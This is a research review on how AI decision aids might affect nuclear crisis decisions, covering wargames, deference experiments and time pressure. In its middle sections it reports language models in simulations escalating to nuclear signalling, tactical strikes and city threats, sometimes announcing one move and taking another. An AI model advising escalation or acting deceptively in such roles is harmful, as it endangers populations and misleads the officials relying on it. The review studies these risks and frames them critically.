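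An invented example shows how deference could harm a group even when the AI is more accurate than any of its members. Five advisers must judge whether an attack is real. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right about 84 percent of the time, because the others often outvote those who are wrong. The advisers then consult an AI system that is right 80 percent of the time. If they always defer to it, the group's accuracy falls to 80 percent. If they follow it only when they are split three to two, the group's accuracy rises to about 88 percent.

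The benefit of a majority vote depends on the advisers forming their own views and making different mistakes. A vote adds little if they have all read the same faulty intelligence report. They would also have to reach their judgements before seeing the AI's, because once they have read its conclusion, they are no longer independent checks on it.

Bureaucratic politics could also affect how much weight the AI's advice gets. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the agencies with the most money to build the best systems, which could give the Department of Defense more influence than the State Department. A president who heard the same recommendation from the defense secretary and the Pentagon's AI might count it as two independent opinions, even if both relied on the same assumptions.

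### Trust in a nuclear setting

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an Institute for Security and Technology exercise on similar questions in a nuclear context. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. The players, including AI researchers and policy specialists, advised a leader in a crisis between four fictional countries. AI's role grew over the game, from combining data to supporting decisions and then to helping select targets.

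The players had more confidence in human sources than in machines. Wehsener and colleagues do not measure the size of the gap, and they describe no control group. The discussions suggest that AI researchers and policymakers distrusted the AI for different reasons. The researchers asked whether the systems in the game were realistic, while the policymakers distrusted systems they found hard to understand, realistic or not. Some players said that officials have learned how far to doubt human intelligence but not how far to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people probably overestimate human intelligence too.

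Players had little objection to an algorithm for reducing casualties but were far more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some were willing to keep AI systems running during a crisis to see how accurate they were, but were not comfortable relying on them. It could be hard to avoid relying on them, because an official who sees "attack likely" on a screen cannot easily forget it, even if the system is only on trial.

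Wehsener and colleagues think a room of decision-makers with little technical knowledge would probably have produced very different results, because the AI researchers knew what to ask. Few people with that knowledge would be on an emergency call with a president. The players' scepticism may therefore show only what well-advised officials would do.

### Confidence and rank

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) gives a fuller account of the European Leadership Network's workshop. Each group played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technologies. In the second, the designers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, they kept these and added AI warnings that pointed out where bias might enter a decision but did not recommend what to do.

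Participants said they trusted AI selectively. When its output matched what a group expected, they took it as confirmation, and one recalled that "it confirmed what we were already thinking". When it contradicted them, they were more likely to set it aside than to find out why. This is partly reasonable, since people with good evidence should doubt a machine that disagrees with them. But a group that accepts only advice it already agrees with will become more confident even when it is wrong.

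Rank and manner also affected who was heard. Participants described meetings in their own careers at which senior people dominated, or staff told leaders what they thought the leaders wanted to hear. In the exercise, groups deferred to people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise. Many groups still argued openly, but participants said it was hard to reopen a question once a provisional consensus had formed. An AI output that supports the first confident speaker could make that consensus form sooner.

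The workshop mainly produced ideas to test rather than measurements of behaviour. Pogrebna and Paul do not report how often groups escalated in each round, and many of the comments are about what participants thought real leaders would do. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so even if groups had done better in the third round, it might have been because they had already played the crisis twice. Randomising the order for each group would separate the effect of the warnings from that of practice.

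### Teams that automated the launch

The International Crisis Wargame is much larger, but its results concern nuclear command systems, not AI advice. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from 580 players in 115 teams, who played online or at universities, military colleges and other sites in several countries. More than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, but only 16 percent had nuclear expertise, and 18 percent were students or early in their careers.

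Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. Members chose roles such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser. The researchers randomly varied whether the team had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had the same kind of weapon, so that both sides, one side or neither could have it. Each team wrote a plan for the initial crisis, and most then wrote another for a full invasion in which the neighbour was considering a nuclear first strike.

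No team used nuclear weapons in the initial crisis, but 9 percent did after the invasion, and all of those teams had the cyber weapon. Among teams that had it, 21 percent used nuclear weapons if they faced no such threat themselves, compared with 11 percent if they did face one. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in a new weapon was more dangerous than fear of one. Players often combined the cyber attack with air strikes or special forces raids on the enemy's nuclear arsenal, although they had been told in the briefing that it was unclear how long the cyber weapon would work.

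Players whose command system was vulnerable more often said that this made them cautious, because they couldn't be sure their weapons would fire. But according to Schneider and colleagues, many of these teams responded by giving lower-ranking commanders permission to launch or by automating the launch. One team told commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Another planned to advertise its "dead hand" orders, a reference to the Soviet system for retaliating even if the country's leaders were dead.

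If an enemy can cut the link between a leader and the weapons, a weapon that needs no link can still deter an attack. But nobody may be able to stop it after a false alarm. The team that authorised retaliation for an attack on its command system also made a nuclear response possible even if no nuclear weapon had been used. A computer fault that looked like a cyber attack might have started a war.

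Leaders may accept this risk less readily than the game suggests. Teams had no opponent and never learned the results of their plans, so they got the apparent security of automation without ever facing a malfunction. Schneider and colleagues also don't report how many teams chose to automate or delegate.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly predicts that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. The players' behaviour in the wargame gives this prediction some support. It also suggests that a government would be under the most pressure to break a promise to keep a human in the loop when its leaders believed an enemy could silence them.

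Sometimes a team restrained one of its members. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, and another team rejected a member's proposal to disable the enemy's arsenal and then launch a nuclear attack. A US president's advisers cannot overrule the president in this way, so a game in which the team decides may underestimate how often one determined leader would launch.

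### The price of counting teams

Even the International Crisis Wargame was small when counted in teams, which is the unit that matters when players decide jointly. Only 97 teams played the second scenario, or about 24 in each of the four conditions. Of the teams that had the cyber weapon but were not vulnerable, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, which is about five teams. None of the teams that were only vulnerable did. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in 20. If an analyst wrongly counted the roughly 120 players in each condition separately, chance would appear to produce the same split less than one time in a million.

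Researchers can recover some information by surveying each player privately, as Schneider and colleagues did after each scenario. But teammates have heard the same arguments, so their answers tend to be alike. If N people play in teams of m, and ρ is the correlation between teammates' answers, the data contain about as much information as answers from N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent people. For 100 players in teams of five, that is 100 people if ρ is 0, about 56 if ρ is 0.2, and 20 if teammates always agree.

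A wargame on AI advice would therefore need many players. Detecting a rise in nuclear launches from 21 to 31 percent would take about 300 respondents in each group of a survey, but about 300 teams in each group of a wargame, or 3,000 players in all if each team had five. Schneider and colleagues needed two years for 115 teams, so at their pace this would take about ten years. Detecting an effect as large as the one Burga found would take only about 50 teams in each group, or about 500 players in all, if teams launched at the same rates as his individual participants.

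Researchers could save money by having every team play both with and without the AI aid, in random order, and comparing each team with itself. But a team misled by the AI in its first game might distrust it in the second. Researchers could also ask players to record a private decision before the discussion begins. Comparing these decisions with the team's final plan would show whether the discussion had corrected the AI's influence or spread it.

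Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that much of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in learning how and why players reach their decisions, which they can explain in a discussion afterwards. The Carnegie exercise, for example, could not measure the effect of an AI adviser, but it did show what experts wanted to know about one. A larger study could then test whether answering those questions changes what a team decides.

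### The game still to be played

Rautenbach wants experimental wargames to fill this gap. He argues that researchers should pay less attention to fully autonomous weapons and more to subtler changes, such as in how information reaches leaders, how confident they are in predictions and how little time they have. He thinks wargames suit these problems because players must make a series of decisions with partial information, and no one knows the right answer in advance. But simplifying the rules enough to run a game many times may remove the complications that make a real crisis difficult.

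None of the games described here combines AI advice, a nuclear setting and a randomised comparison.

| Game | Did players receive AI advice? | Was the setting nuclear? | Did researchers randomise the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | No, the AI belonged to a rival | Yes, though the measured choices were mostly conventional | Yes |
| Chivvis and Kavanagh | Yes, from a hypothetical assistant | No, a blockade of Taiwan | No |
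| Wehsener and colleagues | Yes, as part of the scenarios | Yes | No |
| Pogrebna and Paul | Yes, from a prototype simulation | Yes | No, all groups played the same rounds in the same order |
| Schneider and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |

Rautenbach is using experimental wargames to study AI decision aids in nuclear crises for his doctorate at the University of Leicester, according to his European Leadership Network profile, *Peter Rautenbach*. He does not appear to have published results. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology brought together more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society for another scenario exercise, described in its *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compares human players with language models in a crisis between the United States and China.

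## Do language models give more escalatory advice than human experts?

Language models do not consistently give more escalatory advice than human experts. Two studies gave human experts and language models the same conventional crisis. In one, the models were more cautious than the experts on some choices and more aggressive on others. In the other, GPT-4 was less aggressive than the humans. In a 2026 tournament between newer models, most games reached nuclear use, but no humans played and the rules rewarded escalation.

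The answer matters because the effect of a decision aid depends on what it recommends as well as on how far people defer to it. Burga wrote the false warning in his experiment, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice to strike but not how often a real system would give it. Suppose a model recommends a strike in a share r of false alarms, and people launch at rate a when it does so and at rate b when it advises holding fire. The overall launch rate is r × a + (1 − r) × b. In Burga's reliable-AI group, a was 31.4 percent. If b were 3 percent, a model that recommended a strike in one in ten false alarms would lead to launches in 5.8 percent of all false alarms, compared with 8.8 percent among people with no AI. If it recommended a strike in half of them, the launch rate would be 17.2 percent, even though people deferred to it just as much. Under these assumptions, the aid raises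 the launch rate only if it recommends a strike in more than about one in five false alarms.

### Forty-eight expert teams and their simulated counterparts

Max Lamparth of Stanford University, Jacquelyn Schneider of the International Crisis Wargame, and their co-authors ran the larger comparison, *Human vs. Machine*, in which 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. Some accounts give 107 experts, a figure from an earlier version of the study.

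Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats harassed an American carrier group near Taiwan. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, teams set the rules for opening fire and decided how much control to give a new AI defence system. In the second, they planned a response after the system had killed Chinese fishermen. The options ran from diplomacy to invasion but did not include nuclear weapons.

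To simulate teams, the researchers gave the same briefing to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players and then filled in the team's answers. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. They told the models to imitate human players as accurately as possible, so a difference from the experts may reflect a poor prediction of human behaviour rather than the advice the model would give a president.

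| Measure | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options chosen about as often as the experts chose them, out of 21 | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a cautious first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The experts and all three models changed their choices depending on whether China wanted to seize control around Taiwan or keep the status quo. Where models and experts chose an option "about as often", this means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 expert teams and 80 simulated ones, the two rates would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be significant if about half the teams chose the option.

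The models were more escalatory than the experts on some choices and less on others. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system choose targets, provided a human decided whether to fire. After the deaths, all three more often chose to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 was more inclined than the experts to call up reserves or start a draft, and GPT-4o was more inclined to use special operations.

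The table's figures for aggressive moves depend on a broad definition. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted the number of de-escalatory options a team chose from the number of aggressive ones. They counted 12 of the 14 entries for the second move as aggressive, including "defend", "preserve status quo/deter" and gathering foreign intelligence. A team that defended its ships, collected intelligence and opened talks would therefore count as aggressive. The researchers call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players with one another. The gap between 65 and 86 percent suggests that GPT-4o took more forceful or active measures after a cautious start, but it does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o was more willing to start a war.

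The results also depended on how the researchers asked for a decision. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated a team's choices directly, they were less aggressive than the experts, and writing out a discussion first brought them closer to the experts. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion grew longer. Other writers sometimes omit these differences. For example, Kenneth Payne, who ran the 2026 tournament, summarises the study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the humans.

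The researchers also removed the president's priorities from the briefing to test their effect. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of 100, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 was 24 percentage points less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4o was 10 points less likely. Protecting American lives, which came first on the list, may have influenced the models most. Officials who want restraint might therefore get more forceful advice from a model than they intended because of how they ranked their aims.

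Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model's choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". An official who asked one of these models how a hawkish cabinet and a dovish one would respond to a warning might get the same answer for both.

### Nine officials against GPT-4

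In the smaller comparison, the humans acted more forcefully than GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute and Mercatus Center held in December 2023. Nine people played a committee of deputy cabinet officials and military leaders, while GPT-4 played all nine roles on a second committee. Institute staff played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns. The institute adapted its scenario from one developed at Stanford's Hoover Institution, where Schneider directs the wargaming programme, so the game tests GPT-4 in much the same crisis as the larger study.

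The human committee authorised lethal force, if necessary, to reach a disabled American destroyer. It ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming, prepared to escort merchant ships through the strait, and warned that China's attack on a US satellite would count as an act of war. GPT-4 recommended defensive rules of engagement, talks, limited sanctions and help for Taiwan's computer networks. Both committees could choose tactical or strategic nuclear strikes, but neither's reported recommendations included any.

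China backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4 it seized two small Taiwanese-held islands and kept up its blockade in preparation for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the China team, which would mean that the less escalatory adviser made the crisis worse. But this was one game, and the China team consisted of Americans who were not fully separated from the human committee's discussions, so they may have known more about the humans' resolve than a real opponent would.

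Even if caution invites aggression in a territorial dispute, the same reasoning does not apply to a false missile alarm. An opponent that is not attacking gains nothing when a president holds fire, and a strike would be a disaster. Whether an aid can tell these situations apart therefore matters more than its general tendency to escalate or hold back.

The game also gives some indication of how officials might use a model's advice. GPT-4 proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering propaganda that the humans had not considered. Afterwards, the humans said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. They had no such assistant during the game, so their answers are hypothetical. GPT-4 also left some questions unanswered, and the organisers chose not to repeat them.

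### What the 95 percent counts

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the tournament behind this year's headlines about AI and nuclear war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose what to do, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

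The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions, which Payne had given hidden values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for nuclear attacks on cities. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Level | What it includes | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling (125 and above) | Announcing that nuclear use is under consideration, or any higher step | 100% | 100% | 93% |
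| Tactical use (450 and above) | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target, or any higher step | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 and above) | Threatening to destroy major cities, or any higher step | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Accounts disagree about what the 95 percent figure measures because Payne uses it for two results. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games (20 of 21), and at least one side reached the level for tactical nuclear use in the same share. Both results appear in the King's College London announcement, signalling in the headline and tactical use in a quotation from Payne. The share for tactical use is higher than any single model's because a game counts if either side reaches that level.

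The count of tactical use may also be too high. It includes all steps from 450 up, two of which (850 and 950) threaten or prepare a strategic strike without carrying one out. A model that threatened a city but never fired a nuclear weapon would therefore count as having used one. Payne reports three such threats before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these came in three different games and nobody fired later, the number of games with nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17, or 81 percent of the total.

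Both figures are far above the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons after the invasion in the International Crisis Wargame. But those teams wrote a single plan for that scenario, while the models had many chances to escalate, in games that lasted 16 turns on average. If each side independently had a 5 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn, about 81 percent of 16-turn games would include nuclear use (1 − 0.95³²). A model that rarely recommends a strike when asked once could still produce one in most long games.

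All-out nuclear war happened just three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The two cases involving GPT-5.2 came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 reached the level for tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all its games with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand, although two of the six open-ended results aren't independent, because they come from one game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The result is worrying for launch on warning, where leaders have only minutes to decide. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming texts. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated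 faced "total annihilation". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

### The model, the prompt or the rules

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, a commentary published in September, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, managed by AI players. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When they then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

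They suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and their games, unlike Payne's, left goals open and had no menu of moves. They don't know which of these differences mattered.

The tournament's rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. A model that made a concession would usually have lost territory, and the score did not count the people a strike would kill. Someone trying to win would have reason to escalate even if they would never do so as a real leader.

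The rules can't be the whole explanation, because the models responded to them differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines shows that the scenario mattered too. Researchers could separate these influences by running every model with and without an assigned goal, and with and without a menu. With three models, that makes 12 combinations. Playing 30 games of each would take 360 games, which is feasible with models.

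If the goal turns out to be the main cause, an AI aid would not necessarily be safer. Officials who consult one in a crisis will probably state their goals, such as holding an island or protecting a fleet. Lamparth and colleagues found that adding a president's priorities made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire. Staff could at least test how much a model's advice changes when they reword the goal, which would be harder to do with a general.

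Panda and Reddie think the models' training texts explain much of the escalation. Classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve at length, but there is much less writing about how to calm a conventional war or end a nuclear one. Payne points to a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. He suggests that this made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, though deadlines could overcome that reluctance, but says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Both explanations could be right, since the ratings could affect how readily a model acts on the arguments in its training texts.

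Panda and Reddie also call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames. A wargame is a way to study human judgement, and games between models produce data about models. This is a strong objection to using the tournament to predict how a war between human leaders would unfold. It is weaker against using the tournament to study what an AI aid might recommend, although the models were playing leaders who wanted to win rather than advising a leader.

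Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings, that he tried only a small number of possible crises, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. He also argues that simulations with AI are useful only if researchers check them against human reasoning. His tournament had no human players, so it did not include a direct check.

### How quickly the evidence ages

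Concern about escalation by language models goes back at least to Rivera and colleagues (2024), who include Lamparth and Schneider. Their study found that models acting on their own in simulated conflicts showed a tendency to escalate and could fall into arms races. A first version appeared in January 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so its results cannot describe current systems.

The two comparisons with human experts also used old models. The George Mason game used the December 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newest model in the Stanford study was GPT-4o. All three models in Payne's tournament came later. Since then, OpenAI has begun to release GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic has launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google has announced Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models do not necessarily behave more like experts. In the Stanford study, GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer options than GPT-3.5 did, although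 its simulated discussions were better.

### The person who decides

In these games, no human received a model's advice before deciding what to do. The Stanford teams never saw what the models chose, George Mason's two committees worked separately, and Payne's tournament had no humans to advise. The studies of deference did give people advice, but the researchers usually wrote it or controlled whether it was right.

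A more escalatory adviser does not necessarily lead to more strikes, because leaders may follow its advice less often. If a president followed an AI aid's advice to strike one time in five and human advisers' advice one time in two, the AI would have to recommend strikes two and a half times as often to cause as many. The experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's study also discounted AI, though they were judging an assessment rather than a recommendation to strike.

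Participants in the European Leadership Network's workshop said they favoured AI output that matched what they already expected. If leaders do the same, one inclined to strike might adopt a model's forceful suggestions and ignore its proposals for talks, while a cautious leader might do the reverse. The same model could then push two leaders in opposite directions, and its average aggression in games against other models would not predict either decision.

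## Do AI aids save time or use it up?

AI aids can save time or use it up. In laboratory work, people under time pressure decided faster when they saw an AI's answer before forming their own, and soldiers with AI search tools got more done in half an hour than soldiers without them. But the experts in the Carnegie exercise slowed down to question their AI assistant, and the professionals in Whyte's study asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. No known experiment has timed people deciding on a nuclear launch with and without AI advice.

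### Minutes gained and minutes used

People often confuse three quantities when they argue about AI and time. The time available runs from when a leader can start deciding to the last moment an order would still work. The time saved in analysis is how much sooner a machine produces an assessment than people would. Deliberation time is how long the leader spends weighing the choice.

An incoming missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide. The nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Lewis calculates in *Reframing nuclear de-alerting debate towards maximizing presidential decision time* that, after allowing for the launch itself, the United States would have at most 28 minutes to detect a Russian attack, assess it and decide to fire its land-based missiles, or 18 minutes to decide to fire those on submarines.

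In a hypothetical crisis, officers need 18 of the 28 minutes to detect and assess an attack, and an AI system cuts this to 14 minutes.

| | No AI | President questions the AI | President accepts the AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available to the president | 10 min | 14 min | 14 min |
| Checking whether the attack is real | 4 min | 9 min | 1 min |
| Weighing the response | 6 min | 5 min | 5 min |
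| Total deliberation time | 10 min | 14 min | 6 min |
| Unused time | 0 min | 0 min | 8 min |

AI saves four minutes of analysis in both AI columns. The president who questions it deliberates four minutes longer than without AI, but has a minute less to weigh the response. The president who accepts it deliberates four minutes less and leaves eight minutes unused, which he or she could have used to wait for radar to confirm the attack. So we can learn little about whether leaders would deliberate longer from a study showing that AI speeds up analysis.

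How much time AI could save also depends on what takes up the officers' 18 minutes. An AI system can't start its analysis until satellites detect the missiles' plumes, and it can't get a defense secretary to the phone any sooner. If most of the delay comes from assembling people, faster analysis would give the president very little extra time.

### What researchers can record

Researchers can time decisions in several ways, and each can mislead.

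| Measure | What researchers record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Minutes from the start of the scenario to the final decision | It includes confusion and hesitation as well as thought |
| Information opened | Which reports or screens a person opens before deciding | People may open a report without reading it, or read a summary instead |
| Share of the window used | Response time divided by the time available | It depends on when the window starts |
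| Delay before a first commitment | Minutes until the person first favours an option | People may not report a preference they already hold |

The last measure can reveal an effect that response time misses. Suppose two people each take six minutes to order a strike. One weighs the evidence for four minutes before leaning towards a strike. The other sees an AI recommendation, settles on a strike within one minute and spends the remaining five choosing targets. Their response times are the same, but the second person spent much less time deciding whether to strike. Researchers could detect this by asking participants to move a slider between "hold fire" and "launch" throughout the scenario. The slider might encourage people to commit early, so the control group would need one too.

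### How a deadline hides the effect

A fixed deadline makes a simulated crisis realistic but conceals how long people would have liked to think. Suppose that with no deadline, people would take an average of eight minutes to decide without AI and ten minutes with it, because they stop to question the advice. Individual times are normally distributed around each average, with a standard deviation of three minutes. If the researchers stop everyone after six minutes, the recorded averages are about 5.5 minutes without AI and 5.9 with it, so the two-minute effect shrinks to about 20 seconds.

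Researchers can recover some of the lost information from the number of people who run out of time. In this example, the deadline would cut off about 75 percent of the control group and 91 percent of the AI group. Researchers can record these people as undecided at six minutes instead of treating six minutes as their decision time. Medical researchers use the same method, survival analysis, when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died.

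Another remedy is to randomly assign some participants a much longer time limit. Researchers could then measure how AI changes the time people want to deliberate, and use the short-deadline group to see what people choose when they have less time than they want. Burga's nuclear experiment and Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task both had short time limits, so neither can show whether the AI's advice made people want more time or less.

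### Playing the president without an AI

The closest baseline without AI to a real missile alert is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute designed it. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

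The Guardian journalist Julian Borger (2021), in *'15 minutes to save the world'*, describes playing it. He sat at the president's desk until a siren sounded and a military officer led him to an underground situation room. A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles leaving Russia, probably heading for American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die, while another said that helicopters were coming to evacuate him. A general pointed to a clock showing 12 minutes and 44 seconds and warned that the country would lose all its land-based missiles if he had not decided by the time it reached zero.

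An aide then laid out three strike options. The most limited would kill between 5 and 15 million Russians, and the most extensive between 30 and 45 million. Borger rejected all three and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining arsenal only if missiles landed and officials confirmed that the attack was real.

His account shows that elapsed time is a poor measure of deliberation. He took a few minutes to remember that he could order someone to turn off the siren, and he wasn't sure whether the noise had made him miss something important. He spent the last few minutes of the countdown frozen, unable to think of anything else to do. He used the whole window but was disoriented or stuck for much of it. Weiner told Borger that some participants seemed to pick an option just to end the experience, so a quick decision may not be a confident one either.

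Real presidents might lose time in similar ways. Borger reports that the researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision. An AI aid that summarised the commotion briefly and clearly might give an unpractised president several more minutes to think, but one that gave spoken advice while the general and the secret service were talking would add to the commotion.

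Accounts of what participants chose differ. Kütt told Borger in December 2021 that the great majority had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. But Riles wrote in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, her notes to a podcast interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants launched. The figures may cover different groups. They may also count conditional orders differently, since Borger neither picked an option on the table nor declined to retaliate.

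The menu of options itself probably raised the launch rate. Weiner ran a separate survey experiment in which some respondents saw only nuclear options and others also saw an option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they saw that option, including some who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. In related surveys about Iran by the psychologist Paul Slovic, Daniel Post of the US Naval War College and others, some people who had declined a strike chose a less deadly one when it appeared beside a deadlier one.

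An AI aid that drafts options would save staff time. But these surveys suggest that if it listed several strikes and left out waiting, it could make a launch more likely, even without recommending one. Weiner wants any briefing to give the choice not to launch as much visual and spoken emphasis as the other options, and the same rule could apply to an AI aid's screen. Slovic (2026), in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, lists the manuscript on the explicit-options survey, by Weiner, Slovic, Kütt and others, as unpublished.

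No known publication reports how long the project's participants took, what they asked for or when they settled on an option. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), a page from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, announces a talk by Weiner on one experiment and two controlled observations. The page reports that the results cast doubt on whether a president would weigh an incoming strike rationally, but gives no figures.

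Researchers may be able to work this out from the data behind *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025). Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in a data archive, with release set for 1 December 2025. If the transcripts include times, they would give a first measure of how people without AI use their time during a simulated missile alert. The interviews might show which quick decisions came from conviction and which from a wish to escape the situation.

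Anyone who uses the data will need to define the window carefully. Princeton SGS and Borger describe 15 minutes, which may include the briefing, while Riles gives participants seven minutes to decide. A participant who decided after six minutes would have used 40 percent of the longer window but 86 percent of the shorter one.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Researchers have measured both speed and accuracy in the laboratory, though not in military tasks. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024), motivated by settings such as emergency rooms, compared showing people an AI's answer before they decided, showing it only after they had given their own answer, and mixing the two.

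Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's answer first were significantly faster than those who saw it afterwards or not at all, and in some circumstances they were as accurate. Time pressure slightly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's answer after giving their own, though Swaroop and colleagues think this probably depends on how rushed people were at each stage.

An AI aid can save time or use it up depending on when its answer appears, because checking an answer can take less time than working one out. Suppose it takes three minutes to form a view from scratch, one to check someone else's and one to reconsider after new advice. A person with no AI needs three minutes. A person who sees the AI's answer first needs one minute, and a person who sees it after forming their own view needs four.

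Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer is slower, but it helps when the AI is wrong, because the person has an independent view to compare with the answer. Someone who sees the answer first may accept it without checking, which saves the most time in the cases where it is most dangerous. In the earlier example of five advisers voting on whether an attack was real, the AI helped only if they had made up their own minds before seeing its conclusion. With only two or three minutes to decide, doing that might take all the available time.

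Horowitz and Kahn gave participants advice after a first answer, which is the slower order, while Burga's participants saw the AI's assessment alongside the evidence. If the order affects reliance on a nuclear warning as well as speed, it may explain part of the difference between their results. An experiment could test this by repeating Burga's study with one group that sees the AI's assessment only after recording their own estimate of the risk.

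### Did the intelligence experiment measure time?

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, tested AI tools on a task closer to that of a warning centre's analysts. They asked 29 serving soldiers to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles, about two-thirds of which were of little or no use for the task. They randomly assigned the soldiers to work with or without AI. The AI tools could answer questions and cite sources, summarise articles, and label the people and places in them. The control group had a keyword search.

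In Nitzl and colleagues' experiment, soldiers had 30 minutes, including 25 for factual and explanatory questions. On those questions, the 14 soldiers with AI scored an average of 18.2 points and the 15 without it 11.5. Both groups had the same amount of time, so the experiment measured how much they achieved, and Nitzl and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure speed separately. The soldiers with AI rated its effect on their speed at 3.9 out of 5, but this rating only reflects their opinion.

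At the control group's pace, reaching 18.2 points would have taken about 40 minutes instead of 25, so the AI saved the equivalent of roughly 15 minutes. The groups were so small that the true gap between their scores could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 12 points, or 4 to 25 extra minutes. The estimate also assumes that the control group would have kept up its pace, but some of its members may have been stuck on questions that more time would not have helped them solve.

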